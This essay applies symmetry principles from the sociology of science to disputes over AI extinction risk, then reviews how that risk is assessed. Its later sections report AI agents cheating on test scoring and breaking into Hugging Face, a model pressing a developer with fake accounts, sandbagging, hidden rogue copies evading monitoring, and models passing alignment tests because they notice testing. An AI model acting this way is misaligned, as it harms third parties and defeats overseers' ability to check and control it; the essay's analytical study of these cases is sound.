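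In the AI test, a sociologist who followed Collins could not cite the system's deception as a cause of anyone's belief. She could show that the testers face their own regress, because a good test for deception is one that detects deceptive systems, but the testers need a good test to know which systems are deceptive. They could calibrate a test by training a system to deceive and checking whether the test detects it. A sceptic could reply, as Collins did about Weber's detector, that deliberately trained deception may look different from deception that arises by accident.

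So Collins's rule would help her see what the testers take for granted. But if alarm spread because the company's new system lied more often, she would miss the cause, since the rule would require her to look for a change among the testers.

Collins allows that analysts might stop bracketing a scientific claim once almost all scientists accept it. In his 2014 article, he imagined that in 30 or 40 years gravitational-wave astronomy might be as unremarkable as radio astronomy. A scholar might then take the waves for granted and look for social causes only for the beliefs of people who still denied that anyone could detect them. Collins's only objection to this was that it wouldn't teach anyone much, but he objected strongly to philosophers who did the same before scientists had settled the question. The physicists moved faster than he had imagined. In February 2016, the team behind LIGO, a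 pair of very large detectors in the United States, announced that it had detected a gravitational wave the previous September.

### Scallops and door closers

In Paris, Michel Callon and Bruno Latour took symmetry in another direction. Callon's best-known study, published in 1986, is about three marine biologists who tried to increase the number of scallops in the Bay of Saint-Brieuc in Brittany. They had seen fishermen in Japan farm scallops by giving the larvae something to attach to. They wanted to know whether the French species would attach too, and they needed the local fishermen to leave the young scallops alone during the experiment. Some larvae attached at first, but later ones did not, and the local fishermen eventually raided the protected scallops.

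Callon described both setbacks in the same terms, saying that the biologists had negotiated with the larvae and with the fishermen, and that both had abandoned the alliance. This is generalised symmetry, which extends the principle from true and false beliefs to humans and non-humans. It requires analysts to describe both in one vocabulary, without treating either nature or society as a fixed background that explains the other. The approach became known as actor-network theory, in which an actor is anything that affects what happens, whether or not it has intentions.

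Latour applied the idea to the mechanical door closer, which replaces a porter who would shut the door after each visitor. The device also affects the people who use it, since a stiff one keeps out anyone too weak to push it open. Latour argued that sociologists who study only people overlook much of what holds a society together.

A follower of Callon and Latour would treat the AI system as an actor alongside the testers. She could write that its false report sent them back to the logs, divided the team and delayed the release. This is true whether the system deceived them or made a mistake, so she can give it a large part in her account without settling the dispute.

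The shared vocabulary causes a problem here that it didn't cause in Brittany. Hardly any reader would think that scallop larvae literally negotiate, but many would take the sociologist literally if she wrote that an AI system had negotiated with its testers. Callon chose his words to avoid favouring humans over non-humans. People who argue about AI risk disagree about whether AI systems have goals of their own at all, and in a study of AI the same words could seem to favour those who think they do.

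### The game of chicken

Collins and Yearley (1992) attacked this approach in *Epistemological chicken*. The title refers to the game in which children run across a road in front of traffic and the last to cross wins. Collins and Yearley thought sociologists of science were playing a version of it, with each new school trying to look braver than the last by doubting something more. The sociologists of the 1970s had doubted that nature settles scientific disputes, and the Paris school now doubted the distinction between people and things.

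Collins and Yearley objected mainly that Callon's apparent radicalism gave authority back to scientists. To say what the scallops did, Callon had to either rely on marine biologists, in which case his account was simply theirs, or study scallops himself, which he was not qualified to do. Collins and Yearley preferred sociologists to study people, which is what sociologists are expert in. In a later reply, which Bouterse quotes, they wrote that when a scientist says "scallops", sociologists see only a scientist saying it and "never see scallops scalloping".

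Latour and Callon (1992) replied to Collins and Yearley in *Don’t throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*. They summarized the charge against them as "bringing back naturalism and technical determinism", meaning that they let nature and machines explain what people do. They answered that Collins and Yearley could imagine only one scale, with nature at one end and society at the other, and so saw any role for scallops as deferring to biologists. They also accused Collins and Yearley of asymmetry, for doubting everything scientists say about nature while taking society for granted and using it to explain the rest.

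Collins and Yearley were right that an analyst who describes what scallops do has to get the description from someone. In the AI case, the sociologist would probably learn what the system did from the company's own engineers, who may have an interest in how she tells the story. But Latour and Callon were right that the facts about society that Collins's method relies on can be disputed too. Whether a tester's bonus affected her judgement may be as hard to establish as whether the system deceived her.

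Bloor continued the dispute at the end of the decade in *Anti-Latour*, the paper that contains his remark about electrons as a common cause. He complained that Latour had misrepresented the strong programme as an attempt to explain nature by society, when it tries to explain what people believe about nature. He also thought that Latour's refusal to separate people from the things they study made the subject harder to understand.

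In *For Bloor and Beyond* (1998), Latour acknowledged a debt to Bloor but said he couldn't keep Bloor's sociology intact "because of its impossible definition of the social world". He objected that Bloor let objects exist but gave them no role. An electron that causes both men's beliefs but explains neither might as well not be there. The rain example partly answers this complaint, because it gives the electron some part in the explanation while keeping the ordinary distinction between physicists and electrons.

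Shapin had already noted sceptics who wondered why interpreting science required a theory of what exists. In 2018, Collins still blamed the popularity of actor-network theory for part of what he saw as the field's decline.

### Explaining a dispute without its outcome

Latour proposed a narrower rule in *Science in Action* (1987), that analysts can't use the outcome of a controversy to explain how people reached it. The rule is useful even to people who reject the rest of his theory. Latour's reason was that scientists can say what nature is like only after a controversy has ended, though they often say it ended because nature turned out to be that way. The next rule in the book applies the same reasoning to society, which is why Latour rejected Collins's explanations as well.

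For Latour, the analyst sets aside the answer to a scientific question as long as scientists are still arguing about it. Once they have settled it, the analyst can accept their answer as they do, and set it aside again if someone reopens the dispute. In the AI test, the sociologist would have to explain how the testers came to agree that the system was deceptive without saying that it had been deceptive all along. She would follow what they did, such as repeating the test or bringing in another team. Once they had agreed, she could call the system deceptive in a study of a later dispute.

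To follow this rule, a historian writing about Weber today has to set aside the later detection of gravitational waves when explaining what physicists decided in 1975. A sociologist who studies warnings of human extinction has no known outcome to set aside. A future catastrophe can't explain why people accept the warnings now, and its absence so far can't explain why others dismiss them, since it could still happen.

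The rule is still easy to break, because people often assume they know how the question will be settled. A writer who says that today's sceptics will look foolish, or that today's alarm will look like earlier panics about technology, is explaining people's beliefs by an outcome that nobody yet knows.

The dispute about extinction might also end without a clear outcome. If governments restricted AI development and no catastrophe followed, some people would say the restrictions had worked and others that there had never been any danger. If the catastrophe happened, there might be nobody left to write about it. So a sociologist who set aside the question of whether the risk is real until the outcome was clear might never be able to return to it.

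But the warnings depend partly on smaller claims that researchers can settle much sooner. For example, they could run the file test a thousand times and vary whether the system is given signs that someone will check its report. If it gave false reports mainly when those signs were absent, the testers who had attributed the original false report to a mistake might change their minds. The sociologist could then stop bracketing the claim that the system lied, but continue to bracket the prediction of extinction.

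## How a symmetrical study of AI risk is done

A sociologist who sets aside whether the prediction of extinction is true still has to decide whose beliefs to explain and where to look for the explanation. In *Scientific Knowledge, Controversy, and Public Decision-Making*, Martin and Richards (1995) compare several ways of making these choices, using a dispute over vitamin C as one example. The chemist Linus Pauling and the surgeon Ewan Cameron claimed that ten grams or more a day could control cancer or ease its symptoms. Specialists at the Mayo Clinic published trials in 1979 and 1985, and neither supported the claim.

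One kind of researcher accepts the trials and asks only why Pauling's followers persisted, which is the sociology of error again. Another treats the affair as politics and records how Pauling won over the health food industry while his opponents had the support of the National Cancer Institute, but doesn't examine the science. A symmetrical researcher studies the trials as well, and examines both sides with "the same repertoire of conceptual tools". She would notice that the Mayo Clinic's doctors designed their trials around their own ideas of how a cancer drug should work, which Pauling and Cameron did not share. This difference helps to explain why the trials convinced the doctors and not Pauling, though it doesn't show that vitamin C helps cancer patients.

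### From a dispute to an explanation

The sociologist could study the dispute over whether people will always be able to switch off an AI system that behaves badly. This is a better subject than AI risk as a whole, which mixes many claims together. Someone can be sure that the off switch will work and still fear what a dictator might do with AI. The dispute is also unresolved, and Martin and Richards recommend unresolved disputes because the researcher can't judge the two sides in hindsight.

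Next she lists the groups and what each one claims. Pinch and Bijker (1984) offer a way to do this in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, where they wanted sociologists to study machines as they already studied scientific facts. Their approach, the social construction of technology, starts by finding the relevant social groups, each made up of people who give a technology the same meaning. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* describes what the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s meant to different groups. To women it was a dangerous machine that caught their skirts and threw them off, while to athletic young men it was a way to impress women. Interpretative flexibility therefore applies to machines as well as to evidence.

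The researcher identifies the groups in the AI dispute by what people say about switching an AI system off. Some think of the system as a tool and expect switching it off to be no harder than closing a program. Others expect a capable system to resist being switched off, because it can't finish any task once it is off. A third group might worry that a company would refuse to switch off a system that earned most of the company's income. Job titles are a poor guide to these groups, since two engineers at the same company may belong to different ones.

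She then collects the same kinds of material from each group. If she reads one side's published papers and the other side's private messages, the first will look thoughtful and the second scheming, whatever they are like. She can interview people about how they came to their views and check their memories against documents from the time. In *AI Safety*, Taillandier (2024) studied how AI safety became a field, using interviews with its experts and texts by philanthropists, machine learning researchers and policymakers. For the off-switch dispute, the sociologist would need matching interviews and documents from people who dismiss the danger.

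A sociologist doing a symmetrical study considers the same possible causes for everyone's beliefs about AI risk, including training, career, funding, the evidence they have seen and the institution they work for. If she asks whether a grant from a foundation worried about extinction has influenced a safety researcher, she must also ask whether owning shares has influenced an engineer, if those shares would lose value when governments delayed new models. In both cases she has to find out whether the belief or the financial interest came first. If the researcher was already worried when she applied for the grant, the money didn't cause her worry, although it may explain why she can write about it full time. The engineer may likewise have joined the company because he already thought its products were safe.

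A symmetrical study has to include evidence among the causes of belief on both sides. A safety researcher may have watched a model work around a shutdown instruction in a test, while an engineer may have shut down thousands of models without trouble. Both are reasoning from experience, and the sociologist can report this without deciding whose experience is the better guide to future systems.

Finally, she follows the claim as it gains or loses credibility. She notes who repeats it, what they leave out and which objections people stop raising. Pinch and Bijker call the end of a dispute "closure", and people can reach it without solving the problem they started with. The University of Missouri–St. Louis's *The Social Construction* gives the example of the air-filled bicycle tyre, which few people liked at first. Dunlop thought it was the best cure for vibration, but sport cyclists, who weren't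 concerned about vibration, accepted it because it made them faster. The dispute over the off switch could end similarly if regulators and companies agreed on a definition of "human oversight" that existing products met. Everyone might then stop arguing without having found out whether a capable system would resist being switched off.

A finished study could find that the groups had tested different systems, or that a parliament had heard the claim only from people with the same funder. It could also show that an argument had persuaded people who stood to lose money by accepting it, which would make funding a poor explanation of its success. Ranking the causes is harder, because worried and unworried researchers may differ in training, funding and evidence all at once, and comparing them then won't show which difference mattered most. No study of this kind could show whether the off switch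 will work.

### The groups behind a phrase

Vassilis Galanos, now a lecturer at the University of Stirling, applied Pinch and Bijker's approach to AI in *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, a talk he gave in Edinburgh on 9 February 2024. In its announcement of the event, *AI Safety and AI Ethics* (2024), the Edinburgh Futures Institute wrote that the story of existential risk seemed to be "pushed by the very people who had invested most" in large language models. This explains the story by its promoters' interests. Anyone studying the question symmetrically would also have to ask who was promoting the rival story, about social harms, and what they had invested in it.

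Galanos finds interpretative flexibility in both "artificial intelligence" and "existential risk". The groups competing to define these terms range from "singularitarians", who expect machine intelligence to surpass ours, to "job-displacementarians", who worry about jobs. AI specialists themselves fall into two camps. Researchers in symbolic AI try to build intelligence from explicit rules and symbols. They remembered the "AI winters", when disappointed investors withdrew their money, and often criticised talk of existential risk. They also dismissed the connectionists, who work on neural networks, as doing advanced statistics. For years many connectionists avoided the label "AI", partly because they feared unrealistic expectations.

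When neural networks began to succeed, connectionists took back the label "AI". Galanos treats this as an attempt at closure by redefinition, like the change in what the air tyre was for, and gives Geoffrey Hinton an important part in it. "AI" came to mean neural networks, and this meaning influenced the European Union's AI Act. This history helps explain why Hinton's warnings carry so much weight. Once "AI" meant the kind of system he had helped to invent, he could warn about it as one of its creators.

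Earlier warnings had come from famous commentators who had made their names in fields other than AI. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, calls them "expanding experts" and traces their statements from 2014 to 2018 through the press and into policy documents in the EU, the UK and the US. The examples in the later talk are the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. AI specialists were largely absent from the debate, and Galanos recommended that policymakers include them.

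Prestige convincingly explains why newspapers printed Hawking's warnings. To keep the account symmetrical, a researcher would also have to ask how far prestige explains trust in well-known people who say there is nothing to fear. A lack of AI expertise can't explain the 2023 extinction statement, since Hinton and Bengio signed it. The recommendation goes beyond symmetry because it assumes that people who build AI are good judges of its dangers. Some safety researchers dispute this, arguing that building a system and foreseeing how it might fail are different skills.

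Galanos also uses the sociology of expectations, which studies how imagined futures affect decisions in the present. A forecast can attract money, recruits and regulation long before anyone knows whether it is right. For the doctoral thesis *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in the UK and studied documents from earlier waves of enthusiasm, beginning in the 1960s. The specialists said that hype could harm their research, because people might expect or fear more than the research could deliver. But many admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to secure funds. Galanos concludes that hype tends to move from one social group to another instead of simply fading.

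This approach suits AI risk because it treats hopeful and frightening forecasts alike, as claims that can bring in money and can also come true. The specialists were describing the field between 2017 and 2019, before ChatGPT, so a promise that seemed exaggerated to them might not seem so today. Their admission is good evidence of how researchers win grants, but not of how far AI will develop.

### Three manifestos

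*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares people who warn of existential risk with accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI as fast as possible, and with critical AI scholars, who study present harms such as surveillance and racial bias. It uses one text for each group. The first is *The Problem* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established organisation that warns of extinction. The second is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the investor Marc Andreessen. The third is the research philosophy that the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) published in 2022.

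Oldenburg and Papyshev read each text as a sociotechnical imaginary. The STS scholar Sheila Jasanoff defines these as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people think science and technology can bring about. On this view, such visions influence laws and budgets by making some choices look natural and others unthinkable. To compare the texts, Oldenburg and Papyshev ask the same questions about each: what future it describes, what view of society it presents, what role it gives to science and technology, and how much power it gives people to change course.

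| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future | Superintelligent AI wipes out humanity unless governments stop its development | Technology brings growth and abundance | Technology serves marginalised communities |
| Society | AI companies and researchers don't take the danger seriously enough | Entrepreneurs create progress and regulators obstruct it | Powerful institutions exclude the people whom technology affects |
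| Science and technology | AI takes over research and people lose control of it | Technology can solve every material problem | Research is political, and not building something can be the right choice |
| Who can change course | Governments acting together | Entrepreneurs in free markets | Communities organising from below |

Oldenburg and Papyshev's main finding is that all three texts are deterministic, because each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt the writer's own remedy. This seems too strong. A doctor who says a patient will die without an operation is not a fatalist, and MIRI's argument for an international halt has the same form. They were also looking for inevitability from the start, since they set out to investigate how the groups "construct AI's future as inevitable". The last row of the table is more informative, because it shows that each writer gives the power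 to act to people whom the other two distrust or ignore. This suggests the three would disagree about AI policy even if they agreed about the risk.

The choice of texts limits what the comparison can show. One investor's manifesto is weak evidence of a group's shared vision, and the three documents had different purposes. Oldenburg and Papyshev mention an earlier study by Bakiner that avoids some of these problems. He analysed 302 responses to the EU's draft AI Act, so companies, campaigners and other groups were all commenting on the same document.

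Oldenburg and Papyshev describe the three positions even-handedly, but they don't explain how anyone came to hold them. They give little attention to training, careers and funding. They also say it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers, whether through lobbying, the media or some other route, and suggest that later researchers interview the people involved.

At the end, Oldenburg and Papyshev recommend a "pragmatic" approach, in which governments try out policies on a small scale and learn from the harms they observe. Whether this is a good approach depends on whether AI risk is real, the question that a symmetrical study sets aside. If MIRI is right that people could lose control of AI permanently, governments may have no chance to apply what they learn. Oldenburg and Papyshev reply to this objection that most AI failures so far have been observable and correctable. They leave open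 whether that will remain true, so a reader who thinks it won't has little reason to accept their recommendation.

### Three per cent and 78 per cent

A sociologist can also study surveys of AI researchers, and two recent ones seem to contradict each other. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports that only 3 per cent of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that 78 per cent of experts thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

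| | O’Donovan and colleagues | Field |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | 99,516 authors of AI papers | 1,090 people, mostly authors from a machine learning conference |
| People who answered | 3,718 for this question | 111 for the whole survey |
| Wording | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" |
| Form of answer | Free text, which the team sorted into 51 categories | A five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" |
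| Result | 3.4% named existential risk | 77% agreed (78% in the abstract) |

The samples differ, but neither is a reliable cross-section of the field, because more than four-fifths of the people invited to each survey never took part and their views are unknown. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6 per cent, but that counts everyone who started the survey, and about 5 per cent of those invited finished it. Field's response rate was about 10 per cent.

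Field also invited AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey, but their answers can explain little of the high figure. Safety researchers made up only about 9 per cent of the respondents. Even if all of them agreed with the statement, about 75 per cent of the others must have agreed too.

The wording matters more. O'Donovan and colleagues asked for a single biggest worry, so a researcher who was very worried about extinction but slightly more worried about misinformation would not count towards the 3 per cent. Field asked people only whether researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which is much easier to accept, and "catastrophic" also covers disasters well short of extinction.

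Another answer in Field's survey shows how much the result depends on which statement experts are asked to rate. While 77 per cent agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43 per cent agreed that such risks "are generally overstated". The two figures add up to 120 per cent, so if the same people rated both statements, at least a fifth of them agreed with both. A sceptic could have used the same survey to report that far more experts think the risks are overstated than name extinction as their main worry (3 per cent).

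The 3 per cent also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement influenced the categories. The team counted an answer about rogue AI and human extinction as existential risk. They put one about relying on AI for important decisions without knowing whether it shared our interests under "alignment and control", a category that held 4.0 per cent of the answers. The "eventual disempowerment of humans" was an example from a third category, which held 1.0 per cent.

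Since existential risk includes a permanent loss of human control, all three categories arguably belong together. They add up to 8.4 per cent, or less if some answers were in more than one category. That is close to the 8.8 per cent for misinformation, which ranked third. The team combined categories elsewhere, reporting that nearly 25 per cent of answers concerned some form of misuse or careless use. But more than nine in ten researchers named something other than extinction or loss of control, so the team's broader point holds even when the three categories are combined.

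People use both figures to argue about priorities. O'Donovan and colleagues, citing a study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, say that AI safety pays attention to long-term, speculative risks. They call their own figure a "corrective" to this and want policymakers to concentrate on risks that already concern the public. Karanam contrasts the figure with warnings that AI will kill everyone, but adds that it "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. Field presents the 78 per cent as common ground between experts who otherwise disagree, and as a sign that most of them take catastrophic risks seriously.

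Each use goes a little beyond the evidence. The 3 per cent figure doesn't mean that the other 97 per cent dismiss existential risk, and most experts don't necessarily expect a catastrophe just because of the 78 per cent figure. The larger survey is also out of date as a guide to current opinion, because researchers answered it in June and July 2024 and companies have since released far more capable systems.

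A symmetrical account treats both numbers as made, in the same sense. Each team decided whom to ask, wrote the question, chose how to record the answers and picked a result for the abstract. This doesn't mean either team made its number up. Someone who repeated the same steps with the same kind of people might well get a similar result.

It would be asymmetrical to explain a survey result one dislikes by the interests of the people who ran the survey, but accept another result as simply what researchers think. O'Donovan and colleagues come close to doing this when they point out that an organisation focused on existential risk ran an earlier survey, in which 2,778 researchers gave probabilities of human extinction or disempowerment. Their own team works in the STS department at University College London and says that it began with an interest in making AI research more democratic. If interests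 matter for the earlier survey, they matter for this one too. The reasons each team gives for its questions also matter, and a reader can judge them separately from the team's interests.

### What people in the dispute tend to miss

People in a dispute are often good at explaining their opponents' beliefs and less curious about their own. Field suggests that some experts doubt the risk because they don't know the research on it. As evidence, he reports that experts were less likely to say catastrophic risks are overstated if they were familiar with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation.

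The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. Familiarity had almost no correlation with agreeing that researchers should be concerned, which is the statement the 78 per cent figure refers to. It is also unclear which came first, since people may learn the vocabulary because they are already worried about AI. Field also found that the most concerned experts knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. A sceptic could therefore reverse the explanation and say that people are alarmed because they don't understand how the systems work. Anyone who accepts one of these arguments on such evidence should take the other just as seriously.

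O'Donovan and colleagues' own explanation is that a few powerful technology leaders and prominent scientists dominate the public debate. This may be why extinction gets so much attention. But newspapers were also full of warnings about fake news in the summer of 2024, which might help explain why so many researchers named misinformation.

Both surveys also suggest that people who argue about the danger of AI are partly arguing about what AI is. Field found that experts' beliefs formed two clusters: one in which AI is a tool that people can control and switch off, and one in which it is an agent that may develop drives of its own. These are much like the groups that Pinch and Bijker looked for among cyclists, although Field found them by statistics. O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers whether artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with abilities as broad as a person's, was inevitable.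 Of those who thought so, 5 per cent named existential risk or alignment as their main worry and 2 per cent named hype. Among those who disagreed, the figures were 1 and 10 per cent.

Two researchers who accuse each other of exaggeration or complacency may therefore agree about how dangerous an uncontrollable agent would be but disagree about whether anyone will build one. People who assess the risk directly can use this to decide which claim to test, but not to predict the result. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent and someone who puts it at 50 per cent could both accept everything these studies found without changing their estimates. Even if all 3,718 researchers had named extinction as their greatest worry, they could all still have thought it unlikely.

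## How the risk itself is assessed

Assessors have to study AI systems and the companies that run them to find out how likely an AI catastrophe is. They start with a threat model, which describes how the harm could come about. Then they ask whether existing systems could do what it describes, whether those systems are inclined to, and whether anything would stop them. They combine the answers into a judgement about the risk.

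### Threat models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers three threat models: misalignment in high-stakes settings, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. A misalignment catastrophe might begin inside an AI company. Suppose engineers let an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer on its own, write and run much of the company's software. The agent starts extra copies of itself without permission, hides them from the company's monitoring, and uses them to get into more computers. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that studies whether AI developers might lose control of their systems, calls this a rogue deployment. METR assessed the risk of one in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI participating.

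Anthropic also considers a less dramatic threat model called "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does poor work across many tasks. An agent helping with safety research could run each experiment slightly badly, so that no single failure stood out.

A threat model becomes more credible when its steps have already happened separately, and less credible when one of them requires something an AI system couldn't get. One of the eight claims in Anthropic's argument about misalignment is that its threat modelling is sufficient. This claim is among the hardest to test, because assessors can't check for routes to disaster that nobody has thought of.

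### What the systems can do

Before Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. This is evidence against any threat model in which an AI system has to manage a long and complicated plan.

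METR also said that these tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. A model that completes a task has shown it can do it, but a model may fail only because the testers gave it the wrong tools or because it wasn't trying. Anthropic therefore has to argue separately that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities from testers.

A model's successes can also mislead. METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes about half the time. In a note that METR (2026) published in January, one of the researchers behind the measure wrote that time horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, but that people overstated how precise the measurements were. A ten-hour time horizon, for example, doesn't mean that a model can work alone for ten hours. Transformer's *Against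 the METR graph* adds that about 34 per cent of the tasks in the collection METR drew on have public solutions, which models have probably seen in training. Models may therefore be recalling some solutions instead of working them out.

### What they tend to do

A very capable system would be harmless if it never tried to do harm, so assessors also need evidence of its disposition. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated with help from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In the reasoning the agents wrote down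 as they worked, their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring. They rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

This could reassure someone who thinks a takeover would require an AI system that wants power, but the argument for catastrophe doesn't depend on such a desire, since people can get in the way of almost any goal. The incident supports one step of that argument, because hundreds of agents broke into another company's computers for something as minor as a test score.

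The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had similar trouble with Mythos 5 when it gave the model a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

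Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether training had improved them or they had noticed that they were being tested. If they had noticed, their good behaviour is weak evidence of how they would behave elsewhere. Testers could compare the two explanations by making the test harder to recognise and seeing whether the models behaved worse. METR (2026) had raised the same problem in March about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement with Anthropic was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the company's assessment.

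Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who took part in the Hugging Face investigation, calls the science of loss of control "nascent" in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She thinks nobody yet has a settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to escape human control. She adds that when a model does well on a company's alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training has improved its behaviour or only taught it to pass the tests.

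### What would stop them

Safeguards include software that monitors agents, limits on the files and networks they can reach, and sealed environments for testing them. The best evidence that a safeguard works would be that skilled people with the same tools as an agent had tried and failed to get around it. Much of the evidence from 2026 concerns safeguards that did not work.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had connected them to the real internet. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its own operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow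 task. As is normal in such tests, it had switched off the protections against hacking that its released models have, so the incidents don't show how well those protections work. They do show that a test environment can fail without the testers noticing.

In its risk report, Anthropic disclosed further lapses. Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists several, including agents that had access to sensitive resources without restrictions or monitoring. Anthropic had also exposed models' written reasoning to pressure from grading during training. This could weaken a safeguard, because monitors read that reasoning for signs of trouble, and a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning whatever it is about to do.

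### Combining the evidence

For a single threat model, the final step can be written as a multiplication:

P(catastrophe) = P(capable) × P(inclined, if capable) × P(safeguards fail, if capable and inclined)

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that current models could carry out a takeover, a 30 per cent chance that models with that ability would try, and a 50 per cent chance that safeguards would then fail. Multiplying these invented figures gives a risk of 0.3 per cent. If next year's models had a 60 per cent chance of being capable of a takeover and nothing else changed, the risk would be 9 per cent. In practice the chance of safeguards failing would probably rise too, since a model that could take over would be better at evading them.

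The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio (2026) chaired with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, bases its conclusion on the first factor. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026, five months before the Hugging Face break-in, it concluded that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously.

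Anthropic relies more on the other two factors. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic kept the rating at "very low" in February 2026 but raised it to "low" in August. It attributed the change to the hacking incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

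The August argument distinguishes misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in general from misalignment that appears only in particular situations. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe general misalignment that it hasn't noticed, citing its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of them. If they do have it, Anthropic thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, so it relies mainly on the models not having this kind of misalignment. It is more confident that the safeguards would handle misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in some situations.

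In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk from its July models was low. They thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of the models' alignment training or the company's safeguards.

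The reassurance may therefore not last long. If limited capability is keeping the risk low, the risk could rise with the next model. Good alignment might keep it low even as models improved, although Anthropic would have to show that each new model was aligned too. When Anthropic published its report, its staff were already making heavy use of an unreleased model, known only as Model 2, that was more capable than Mythos 5. The report covers Model 2, but not the models Anthropic has developed since July.

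Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They agreed with its conclusion but weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. This is a serious objection. Suppose a company's methods rate the risk as low 95 per cent of the time when it is low, and 70 per cent of the time when it is high. A reader who initially saw a 10 per cent chance that the risk was high should still see a chance of about 8 per cent after reading a "low" rating. If the methods missed a high risk only 5 per cent of the time, that chance should fall to about 0.6 per cent.

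### The case against high estimates

Many sceptics accept the evidence of misbehaviour but deny that it shows catastrophe is likely. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that laboratory progress changes the world only after people have built useful products and organisations have learned to work with them. Electric power took decades to transform factories, because owners first had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators demand evidence of safety.

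They also distinguish capability from power. Even a system that is brilliant at planning can do little damage unless people give it access to money, machinery or weapons. An AI system would have to do less important work reliably before an organisation trusted it with important decisions, and a system that pursued its goals in absurdly literal ways would fail long before then. On this view, people can prevent a catastrophe by limiting what AI systems control, even if they never learn to align those systems perfectly.

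The AI Futures Project, which wrote the takeover scenario *AI 2027*, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It argued, among other things, that people had started using chatbots at work without waiting for their employers or regulators to adapt. The incidents of 2026 raise another problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. The agents involved caused harm during testing, before they had earned anyone's trust through years of reliable work. AI companies also use new models for their own research before releasing them, so slow adoption by hospitals and power companies offers little protection against a threat that starts inside an AI company.

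Narayanan and Kapoor later wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with members of the AI Futures Project. The two sides agreed that alignment is unsolved and that AI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed a strong form of artificial general intelligence in the near future. They disagree largely about whether that will happen soon, so evidence of capability should matter a lot to both.

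AI systems also face physical limits. They run on chips and electricity, which come from factories and power stations that people build and maintain. A system that killed everyone would soon lose electricity unless robots could do that work. This is a good reason to doubt that a clever piece of software could quickly cause extinction. It is a weaker argument against a permanent loss of control, because a system could leave people alive and pay, persuade or threaten some of them to keep it running. Christiano's concern about AI systems recruiting human allies is of this kind.

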